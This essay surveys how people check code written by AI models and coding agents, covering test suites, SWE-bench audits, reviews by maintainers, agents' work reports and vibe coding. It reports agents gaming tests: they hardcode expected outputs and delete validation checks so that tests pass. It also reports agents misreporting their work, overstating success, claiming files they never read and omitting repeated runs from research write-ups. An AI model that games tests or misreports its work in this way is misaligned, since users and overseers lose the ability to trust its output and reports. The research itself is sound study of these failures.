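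If a newer model's remaining faults appear on fewer inputs, a few simple tests will catch a smaller share of its wrong programs. Users would still accept wrong code less often overall, because the model writes less of it.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge AI-written assertions about the results of short functions. The participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They took an average of 97 seconds to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do well.

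One function returns the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion about it requires the result to keep repeats from the first list. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right result is a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10% of the people who saw the assertion recognised that it was wrong. Trying the two examples in the function's description would not have revealed the error, because neither has a repeat in its first list.

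In a follow-up, ten other programmers often used an example on which the assertion failed, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. The study's assertions came mostly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its evidence about models is more dated than its evidence about people. Participants also judged statements about code, and the rates may differ for whole programs.

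### Choosing inputs that can fail

A user can learn more from the same number of tests by varying them in ways that might matter. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests by people and coding agents in open-source projects, and reported that people tend to skip inputs they consider unlikely. The agents more often included standard awkward cases, such as missing values, empty lists, zero, negative numbers, and empty or very long text. A person can try these cases by hand. Two more, based on the students' functions, are a list with one item and a list whose important item comes first or last. For an app, it helps to do the same thing twice and then reload the page.

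It is best to work out the expected answer and write it down before running the program, without using the AI's explanation, which may contain the same mistake as the code.

The amounts in a test also matter, because two faults can cancel out, as they did when customers A and C both had $100 orders. The owner can prevent this by giving each customer an amount with its own digit:

```python
orders = pd.DataFrame({"customer": ["A", "B", "C"],
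                       "amount": [1, 10, 100]})
```

Customers A, B and C have orders of 1, 10 and 100, so the correct total is 111. When A has two addresses and C has none, the revenue program prints 12 because it counts A's order twice, B's once and C's not at all. Because each order affects a different digit, this small test reveals both faults and which customers they affect. The table contains no refunds, so the test doesn't check whether the program handles them correctly.

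## Trusting a passed test suite or an agent's report that it has finished

Someone who tries a few inputs by hand at least watches the program run, but coding agents take over that step too. An agent writes the code, runs it, reads any error messages, revises the code and often writes and runs tests before the user looks at anything. The user then sees a summary of the work and a list of passed tests.

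An agent usually keeps revising its code until it runs without errors, so users tend to rely on the passed tests and on the agent's report that it has finished.

Suppose the shop owner asks an agent for a revenue report, and the agent replies that the report is finished and all twelve tests pass. If the agent wrote the tests and gave every customer in the test data only one address, all twelve can pass even though the report counts customer A's order twice.

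### Four shortcuts that experienced developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve used agents daily, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss proprietary work.

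The participants rarely watched an agent work. They mostly gave it small tasks and checked the results afterwards. They found checking slow because there was a lot of code, they hadn't written it, and each revision could have changed something they had already reviewed. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts the participants used to review the code.

Some participants judged the work by the agent's plan, which they had often helped to draft. One, who read the plan and looked at the end result, said, "I don't care what it does in between." Checking a plan takes far less effort than checking code, but it helps only if the agent follows the plan. Other participants had seen agents forget a technical decision hours after making it, or do things nobody had asked for.

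Participants also treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One participant always told the agent to run the tests and show the results, because the results were easier to review than the code. Participants used failed tests to find the parts of the code that needed a closer look.

A third shortcut was to look over what the agent provided, such as its output, reasoning and summary of changes. One participant compared the agent's stated reasoning with the work it did next and its closing summary. This can expose inconsistencies, but an agent that misunderstood the request may still be consistent. Another participant estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when they were wrong.

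When the work was unfamiliar, participants tended to trust the agent because they had little else to rely on. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

Participants checked code more closely when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews show which shortcuts skilled people use, but not how often those people miss wrong code. Participants with generous budgets and small tasks may also have had an easier time than most users.

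#### The case for never reading the code

One participant argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read an agent's code. People would review the tests and take full responsibility for them. If the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted, "we can treat the source folder as a complete black box". When the requirements changed, people would update the tests and let the AI regenerate the program.

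This division of labour is appealing because a test that expects $150 from two particular orders is easy to judge, even for someone who cannot follow the code that produces the figure. It also directs people's attention to what they want, which they know better than the AI does.

But the condition is hard to meet, because tests rarely cover every input and people often discover what they want only when they see a result they don't want. Regenerating the program adds another risk, because anything the tests don't check can change each time. If 5% of the versions that pass the tests had a fault that mattered, and the versions were independent, someone who regenerated the program 20 times would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one faulty version.

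### When an agent always hands something in

Producing something is the weakest sign that an agent has succeeded. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) measured how weak it is by running each of four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem, usually a bug report, and the code from before the fix. It must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

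| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five patches and no success | Share of failed runs from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44% of the patches passed. A user therefore could not tell from the presence of a patch whether a run had succeeded. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches failed. Those tasks account for 95 of its 139 failed runs, or 68%.

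Gemini submitted patches less often, so its patches were more informative. Knowing that Gemini had submitted a patch raised the chance of success from 50% to 71%, slightly above the 67% for Claude's patches. A missing patch did not necessarily mean that Gemini doubted its work. In all five runs of one task, it repeated the same few search commands until it reached the 250-step limit. Those runs wasted time and money, but the user could tell that the task was unfinished.

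Mehta also tested whether the models would leave correct code alone by giving them bug reports for ten tasks in which the bugs had already been fixed. Every model edited the code in 60% to 90% of its runs. An agent's edit is therefore weak evidence that the code needed changing.

#### Why agreement between runs is little reassurance

If a user who doubts an agent's patch runs the agent again and gets the same patch, it may still be wrong. Both runs start from the same model and the same request, so they can misread the request in the same way. Agreement would be reassuring if each run made its own random mistakes, since those would seldom match.

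GPT-5's failures were concentrated on certain tasks. It failed all five runs on 19 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 3 expected if every run on every task had an independent 44% chance of success. For almost every task and model, the five runs either all succeeded or all failed, so a user would often see consistent behaviour whether the patches were right or wrong.

One task concerned Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When a user added a certain kind of data to a table, the library silently converted it to another type, and the fix was to remove the conversion. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that the behavior would change in future. It took 30 to 50 steps in each of its five runs, and every patch failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake five times but took only about seven steps each time.

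Mehta compared the failed patches and calls them nearly identical, which is a little strong. GPT-5's repeated failures scored 0.27 for text overlap (identical patches score 1) and 0.85 on a looser measure of similarity in meaning. Unrelated patches for different tasks scored 0.01 and 0.53. Two patches for the same bug would be more alike than unrelated ones even if they made different mistakes, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect. The Astropy case is clearer evidence of a repeated misreading.

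Asking a different model helps more than running the same one again, but different models can fail on the same tasks. GPT-5 and Llama 4 had many of their repeated failures on the same tasks, and 8 of the 50 tasks were never solved by any model. The participant who trusted two agents when they agreed could therefore still have been misled, because both agents may have misread the task in the same way.

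Running an agent several times can still be worthwhile if the choice between results doesn't rely on their agreement. GPT-5 produced at least one passing patch on 58% of tasks with three attempts per task, compared with 44% with a single attempt. However, recognising the good patch still requires a test oracle.

#### Asking the agent to think first

Mehta then tried to prevent misreadings with extra instructions. In one version, Mehta told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its strategy before editing any code. In another, Mehta told it to first write and run a small test that failed because of the bug. Neither version noticeably changed the overall success rate.

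| Instruction | Model | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the bug and the strategy | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| State the bug and the strategy | GPT-5 | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| Write a failing test first | GPT-5 | 44.4% | 44.0% |

Writing a test first reduced the number of tasks on which GPT-5 submitted five failing patches from 19 to 16. It helped with isolated bugs but hurt in two projects that were more complicated, where Mehta thinks the extra steps left less effort for the repair. Misunderstood requests could also explain part of the result, because an agent that misreads a request will probably write a test for the wrong behaviour and then pass it. These instructions may still help a user who reads the agent's statement and corrects it, which nobody did in the experiment.

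The success rates in the experiment are out of date, as newer models have since appeared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Users of current agents will see fewer failures, but they have no obvious reason to expect the remaining ones to differ from run to run.

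### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

So far a patch has counted as a success if it passed the tests. Like the black-box proposal, SWE-bench Verified applies that standard under fairly favourable conditions. Experienced developers wrote the tests for mature projects, and software engineers later reviewed each task. Researchers have still found many incorrect patches that pass the tests.

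Doubts about such tests are older than coding agents. An early demonstration was EvalPlus (2023), which Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) cite in *SWE-ABS*. It added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a popular benchmark of short, self-contained problems, and AI models' scores fell.

SWE-bench judges a patch by running only the test files that people changed when they fixed the original problem. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on passing patches from three coding agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

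The researchers then had an AI model write tests intended to give different results on the agent's patch and the human fix. It found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. A request may allow several behaviours, so a difference is not necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From their combined results, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong.

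One wrong patch was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In a certain mode, SymPy failed to create points even when their coordinates were whole numbers, and gave an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The human fix corrected the way SymPy recognises imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, which removed the error and let the tests pass, but also made SymPy accept imaginary coordinates. Deleting the `validate` setting from the shop's revenue program would remove its error message in the same way.

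#### Looking harder finds more

Yu and colleagues went further in looking for gaps in the existing tests. They first identified code related to each fix that the tests never ran, and had an AI write tests for it. A test can run a line of code without detecting a fault in it, so they also had an AI write deliberately wrong patches that still passed, then added tests to catch them.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the time. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

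In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The human fix converted the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test used the password "secret", which is already text. They failed when the password was a number.

If the stronger tests are right about every patch, the top agent solved 62.2% of the tasks, and 44% of its wrong patches passed the original tests (s = 0.44). By the same calculation as for a clean run, a passed test suite should have raised a user's confidence in one of the agent's patches from 62% to 79%. That is considerably more than a clean run added for most of the newer models, but about one in five passing patches was still wrong.

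| What researchers added to the original tests | Passing patches found or estimated to be wrong |
|---|---|
| The project's other existing tests | 7.8% |
| Tests comparing each patch with the human fix, and inspection of a sample | about 11% |
| Tests aimed at unvisited code and at deliberately wrong patches | 19.8% |

The table mixes different agents, so the rise from row to row is only suggestive. A comparison on the same benchmark gives some further support. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), also used AI-written tests, along with a more accurate program for reading test results. It found 169 patches in SWE-bench Verified that had wrongly counted as passing, enough to change 11 of 45 places in the ranking. According to Yu and colleagues, UTBoost strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks, while their own method did so for about half.

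The 19.8% figure probably includes some patches that a reasonable user would accept. Yu and colleagues used the human fix as the reference and had AI models vote on whether other solutions were equivalent to it. They did loosen tests that rejected valid alternatives. But a company whose passwords are always text might still accept the 25 Django patches. Whether those patches are wrong depends on which inputs matter to the user, which the bug report may not make clear.

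#### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI, which had commissioned the review that produced SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had seriously flawed tests or descriptions.

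Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required a particular way of solving the problem. In one, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. An agent could write a working fix, call its function something else and fail. Other tests checked for features the description left out.

Mehta's experiment used the same benchmark, so some of the 19 tasks on which GPT-5 always failed may have had tests that rejected correct patches, especially the tasks that no model ever solved. The Astropy case shows that repeated misreadings happen, but the 68% figure may be too high.

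OpenAI also found that several leading models had memorised human fixes, because the projects are public and were probably in the training data. Given a short hint, one model reproduced the exact change for a Django task. A high score on public code may therefore overstate how well an agent will do on a company's private code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It found that some tests were too strict. It also notes that when tests cover too little of a requested feature, a model can pass them with an incomplete fix. Its human reviewers chose low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

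Users' own test suites have both kinds of flaw. If a test rejects a good patch over an irrelevant detail, the agent may spend its time satisfying that detail, and the user may learn to ignore failures. If a test is too weak, a bad patch can pass without alerting the user or the agent.

### Whether a project would accept the patch

Even a correct patch may need more work before anyone can use it. In an open-source project, the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, decide whether to merge a patch (add it to the project). They consider whether it works and whether others will be able to understand and change it later.

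METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared test results with this kind of review twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of these still lacked part of the main functionality, all four came with inadequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the maintainers had spent on an average task.

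In the second, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

METR used that 68% to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, for instance, its adjusted rate was 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across the models, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score.

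Maintainers rejected half the passing patches, but not always because the code gave wrong results. Some patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Many of the complaints about style matter to a company that will maintain the code for years, but not to someone who needs a script for one afternoon.

The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally have. However, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which worked in the agents' favor. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Code quality had been improving from one Claude model to the next, so current agents may well do better.

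### What agents claim about their own work

An agent's report can save the user from following hundreds of individual steps, but only if it is accurate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 435 reports from real developers' conversations with coding agents and compared them with records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), the agent made at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

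Some of these claims may have been true. An agent that tries a feature in one browser and says it works in every browser has gone beyond its evidence, even if the feature does work everywhere. The researchers did not mark a claim as unsupported just because it had no test. A report counted toward the 37% if it contained even one bad claim, so that figure is not the chance that any given sentence is wrong.

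Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. The rest included misreported observations, evidence that did not support the point, and faulty technical explanations. Users had noticed all of these problems, so the sample probably overrepresents claims that are easy to check.

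In one conversation, a user reported that a program was failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the program and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its new code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the change it described but had not confirmed that the change worked.

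Dealing with an inaccurate claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. Those figures cover only the claims that someone caught.

#### Claims of success and admissions of failure

An agent's claim to have finished seems to deserve less trust than its admission that it hasn't. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, and compared their final reports with the records. In all nine reports that the records contradicted, the agent claimed to have completed the task. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted that it had failed or only partly succeeded.

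Several of the false claims were about code that the agents had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. It may have edited the file after its final test. Even a small edit can break a program, so the earlier runs did not show that the delivered file worked. In another case, an agent received feedback that both trial cases had scored badly, and one round later it called its work complete and validated.

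Agents also overstate how much they have looked at. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended with a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. In runs with such claims, agents were also more likely to miss faults the researchers had planted.

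#### Write-ups that mislead without a false statement

A report can be misleading even when each sentence is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement of a method that human researchers had recently published, and Fable 5's method did not help.

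Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a method has no effect but scores vary randomly around an average, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

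The models also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or that they drew on existing work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader could have checked each statement against the files, confirmed most of them, and still been misled. The researchers had to review all the work themselves, which removed much of the benefit of delegating it.

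This was a single, very hard research task, and most requests for code give an agent less reason to exaggerate.

### Getting more from the tests and the report

Users can make both proxies more reliable without reading much code. The easiest step is to rerun the project's whole test suite on the final files, outside the agent's session. This checks the agent's claims about code it changed after testing. It also catches patches like the 7.8% that failed tests SWE-bench had left out.

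For a bug fix, at least one test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A test that passes on both may guard against other damage, but it isn't evidence that the fix works. The user can also supply one expected result before the agent starts, in case the agent misreads the request and bases its tests on that misreading.

To find out whether a test suite would notice a particular fault, the user can put the fault back. Suppose the agent repairs the shop's report by keeping one address per customer:

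```python
report = orders.merge(addresses.drop_duplicates("customer"),
                      on="customer")
```

The owner asks the agent to remove `drop_duplicates` in a temporary copy and run the twelve tests again. If all twelve still pass, none of them can detect an order counted twice. If one fails, the suite covers that fault, but it may not detect that the repaired line still drops customer C's order. Programmers call this mutation testing, and Yu and colleagues used a more elaborate version to strengthen the benchmark.

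It helps to ask for the evidence behind each important claim in an agent's report: which command the agent ran, on which version of the files, and what the output was. The user can also ask what the agent did not finish or test. If the agent admits a gap, that is probably worth believing, but a claim that there are no gaps needs the same checks as any other claim of success.

A second AI can do some of this checking if it has the full record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with what the agent did beforehand. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector checks only whether the agent has described its work accurately, so it would not flag a truthful report that twelve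 inadequate tests had passed.

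## Reading the code, and what happens when the user cannot

A run shows what a program does with one input, whereas the code contains the rules for every input. Someone who can read the code may therefore find a fault before any input triggers it. Suppose the shop owner tells an AI that orders of $100 and $50 should give a total of $150, and the revised program ends like this:

```python
if len(orders) == 2:
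    print(150)
else:
    print(report["amount"].sum())
```

The program now passes the owner's test. But it prints 150 for any two orders, whatever they cost, and for any other number of orders it still counts the duplicated rows. Someone reading the code can see this in the first two lines.

GitHub Copilot did much the same in an experiment reported in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It had to write a program that finds the path with the smallest sum through a grid of numbers, but it used a series of `if` statements to produce the sample answers. One participant thought the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the code must have a special meaning, then realised that Copilot had copied them from the example output.

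Reading also covers lines that a run skips, such as the code for refunds or the `except` line that sets an exchange rate of 1. But it helps only if the reader understands the code. The `merge` line in the revenue program looks harmless to someone who doesn't know how joins work. Even someone who does know has to check the data to see whether any customer has two addresses.

### How programmers read Copilot's code

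Tang and her co-authors gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing code from an early version of Copilot. The participants averaged 5.5 years of programming experience. They had 20 minutes per program to find and repair the faults, 12 in all, and could use Copilot. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and the code editor logged what they did.

Participants often looked back and forth between the code and the comments, which are notes in ordinary English that the computer ignores. The comments contained the requests given to Copilot, so participants were probably comparing those requests with the code Copilot had written. They combined this reading with running the code, which they did about 7.5 times per program.

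Readers could spot some faults without knowing Java. In a program for managing a zoo, Copilot's code for creating a lion gave it feathers. The same code also set the wrong default conservation status, which readers could find only by checking the instructions. Eleven participants praised the style and readability of Copilot's code, though every piece they had to check contained at least one fault.

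The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised Copilot had written it.

| | Told | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Effort, as rated by participants | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Time their eyes rested on the text, per program | 254 seconds | 207 seconds |

The informed group did better on eight of the 12 faults, equally well on three and worse on one. With 14 people in each group, the difference in repairs was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The study doesn't establish why knowing helped. Tang and colleagues suggest that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, but that group spent more time on code relative to comments than the other group did, which suggests the opposite.

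People who request code from an AI already know where it came from, so a label would mainly benefit colleagues who inherit the code. Even the informed participants left 42% of the faults unrepaired. Current models would probably avoid many of these faults, but the ones they still introduce may be no easier to see.

### What beginners can work out

In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well 32 university students could follow AI-written code after one programming course. Each student did five tasks. In each, they read a description of a small Python function and worked out what it should return for three inputs. They then read a version written by Code Llama, an AI model that is now old, and worked out what that code would actually return. Half the versions were wrong, and the researchers reminded students that the code might contain bugs.

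The students gave all three intended results correctly in 95 of the 160 tasks (59%), but all three actual results in only 52 (32.5%). Misunderstanding the description explains only part of the gap. In the 95 tasks where students understood what the function should do, they worked out what the code did in only 40.

One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. For "cat" and "bed", it should return "deb" and "tac". A wrong version reversed the words again after sorting, so it returned "bed" and "cat". A student who assumed the code worked would answer "deb" and "tac" for both parts of the task. Of the 32 students, 29 made this kind of mistake at least once, giving the intended result when the code returned something else.

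Zi and colleagues identify three barriers:

- Unfamiliar style: 18 students met features of Python they didn't know, and 13 met unfamiliar library functions. The model wrote compact code of the kind professionals use, while introductory courses teach longer and plainer forms.
- Overconfidence in the code: students often seemed to reason about what the function was for instead of what its lines did.
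- Little experience: seven students had trouble with basic concepts. One saw a function that called itself, which is a standard technique, and concluded that it must fail.

The 29 students are mostly indirect evidence of overconfidence, since only three said they had assumed the code would work. Some of the others may have guessed the intended result because they couldn't follow the code. Such guesses are right whenever the code is right, so the 32.5% may overstate how much the students understood.

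However, the 32.5% measures how well students predicted the programs' outputs. The study never asked them whether the code was right. Predicting an output is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Half the students said that at least once they thought the code was wrong but could not work out what it would return.

Finishing a task can hide a lack of understanding. Zi and her co-authors describe a study by Prather and colleagues in which 20 of 21 novices completed a programming task with AI. Those who had struggled overestimated their ability, which Prather's team called an "illusion of competence". *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reports that Prather's team also found that students often accepted suggestions without thinking them through, then became confused when errors appeared.

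Respondents to O'Brien's survey reported nearly the same checks regardless of experience, but all of them could program. Experience in one language carries over only partly to another, and some of the experts in Dhanorkar's interviews deferred to their agents when the language was new to them.

### Code that works until someone has to change it

Two studies from 2026 followed students through projects long enough for early decisions to cause trouble later. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden, who spent eight weeks building apps in teams. "Comprehension debt" is the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to change it. One student's code worked at first, but when it needed changes, the student struggled to understand even the simplest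 syntax.

Ahmad calls one pattern in the diaries "verification bypass". A student gets code from an AI and doesn't know enough to spot a mistake in it. The code appears to work, so the student commits it, adding it to the project's stored code. The mistake shows up only later, when the program fails in use. Ahmad argues that by then the mistake is much harder to deal with, presumably because other code may depend on the faulty code.

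The pattern is plausible, but the paper does not count how often it happened, and none of the diary passages it quotes follows a mistake from commit to failure. The quotations show that many students knew the AI could be wrong. Ahmad explains that warnings achieve so little because students often turn to AI for knowledge they lack, and they need that same knowledge to check the answer.

One student avoided this by rewriting the AI's code and making sure they understood it before using it. This takes longer than pasting the code in, but it forces the student to work through every line.

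Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, studied 43 students at a more advanced level at the University of Victoria in Canada, who spent a semester building web applications in teams. In a group discussion, the moderator asked what they did when they could not check information from an AI. One student said, "I would try to keep going." Another said, "Cross your fingers," and four others nodded.

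When students got stuck, some asked another AI to check the code. One who was short of time tried a different model, but it "kept giving similar answers". This fits Mehta's finding that different models can fail on the same tasks. Another student had a database request that kept failing because a time was in the wrong format. The first model suggested one wrong fix after another, but a second model found the cause immediately.

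This student could judge the second model's answer by whether the request failed again. If the program had instead stored the wrong time without an error, the student would have had only the models' answers to go on.

The students who kept control of their projects tended to know the technology already. One had used the same tools in a work placement and reviewed all the AI's code. Another gave the AI only tasks they could do themselves. Others caught up during the project, after the teachers relaxed the deadlines and taught a session on working with AI. They had the AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code and asked it to explain the result. Cassee and colleagues relied on students' recollections and did not measure whether these habits led to fewer faults.

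### Building software without reading it

Some people don't try to read the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this "vibe coding" in early 2025. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) quotes him as saying that developers "forget that the code even exists". *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review that drew on 239 sources for its definitions, found that some developers now also use the term for work in which they inspect and edit what an agent writes.

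Vibe coders usually judge whether an app works by using it. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed more than eight hours of video in which programmers talked through their work as they built software with AI. The programmers typically scanned the new code quickly, then tried the app, often in a web browser. Testing can reveal what the code alone would not. For example, one programmer realised while testing a chat app that it needed a stop button.

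But an app can seem satisfactory even when it doesn't do what its builder meant. One builder asked for historical exchange rates, meaning rates over a range of dates. The AI added a way to choose a single date, and the builder accepted it. Later the builder explicitly asked for a date range elsewhere in the app, but the new code still fetched rates for only one date. The builder blamed the earlier single-date option, which the AI had probably copied.

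These builders could read code when they chose to, and people may work differently when they know others will watch. *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also used videos. The seven live sessions in the study lasted about 16 hours in total and included 254 prompts, or roughly one every four minutes. In that time the builders had to type the request, wait for the AI and try the result, which left little time for careful reading.

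*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman without programming skills who built an app for managing school trips. She first wrote a specification in Romanian, then had the AI build the app, tested it and had the bugs corrected. The AI made significant mistakes, but she ended up with a usable app. The specification probably helped, because it described the right behaviour independently of the finished app. One of her co-authors had built her earlier apps, so she may have had easier access to expert help than most people.

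*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) applies a similar routine to a database app. The testers sent the AI a structured list of bugs and wishes, tested the new version, and repeated this until they were satisfied or concluded that the AI would not deliver the rest. This routine can remove many faults, but only those a tester notices.

#### What changes with experience

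*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally among people with no programming training, novices and professionals. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median ratings.

| Statement, paraphrased | No training | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
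| AI code sometimes looks right but behaves wrongly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three groups knew the code could mislead them, and all ran it to see if it worked. They differed in what they could do when it didn't. About 45% of professionals said they always checked AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked had no training. The survey did not define checking, so some people may have counted a quick run as checking.

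Respondents who spent more time coding without AI also checked AI code more often. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for that time and for how much people used AI, group membership no longer predicted how often they checked. Practice may teach people to check, but careful people may also be more likely to still write code themselves.

The same team's 2025 review collected 132 accounts of how vibe coders dealt with quality, mostly from blogs and articles. In 36%, people did no testing or review beyond running the code. They tested or edited it by hand in 29%, trusted it without checking in 18% and asked the AI to check its own work in 10%. These figures exaggerate how often AI users in general skip checks, because Fawzy and colleagues looked specifically for vibe coding and excluded accounts by experienced developers who had reviewed their code critically.

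Knowledge of computing may help even people who never look at the code. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) had participants recreate existing apps by describing them to an AI, and scored the results only on how closely their behavior matched the originals. Participants who did better in computer science and writing tended to score higher.

### Is AI-written code like a compiler's output?

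Most programmers never look at the machine instructions that a compiler makes from their code, and nobody considers this careless. By analogy, a user who describes an app in English should not have to read the Python or Java that an AI produces from the description. The code would be an intermediate product, and users would judge the software by what it does. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* treats this as a serious possibility but concludes that it did not yet hold for complex software in 2025.

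There are good reasons for this view. Reading code takes time, and the programmers in Tang's experiment missed many faults even when they knew an AI had written it. Compilers have bugs too, and people trust them largely because of their record. A shop owner who hires a programmer doesn't read the code either. AI models have also improved considerably since 2025.

But a compiler starts from a much more exact description than an AI does. The rules of a programming language define what almost every valid program should do. The compiler must produce instructions that do the same thing on every input, and an engineer can check this without asking what the programmer had in mind. For CompCert, a compiler for the language C, researchers have proved mathematically that most of the translation preserves the program's meaning.

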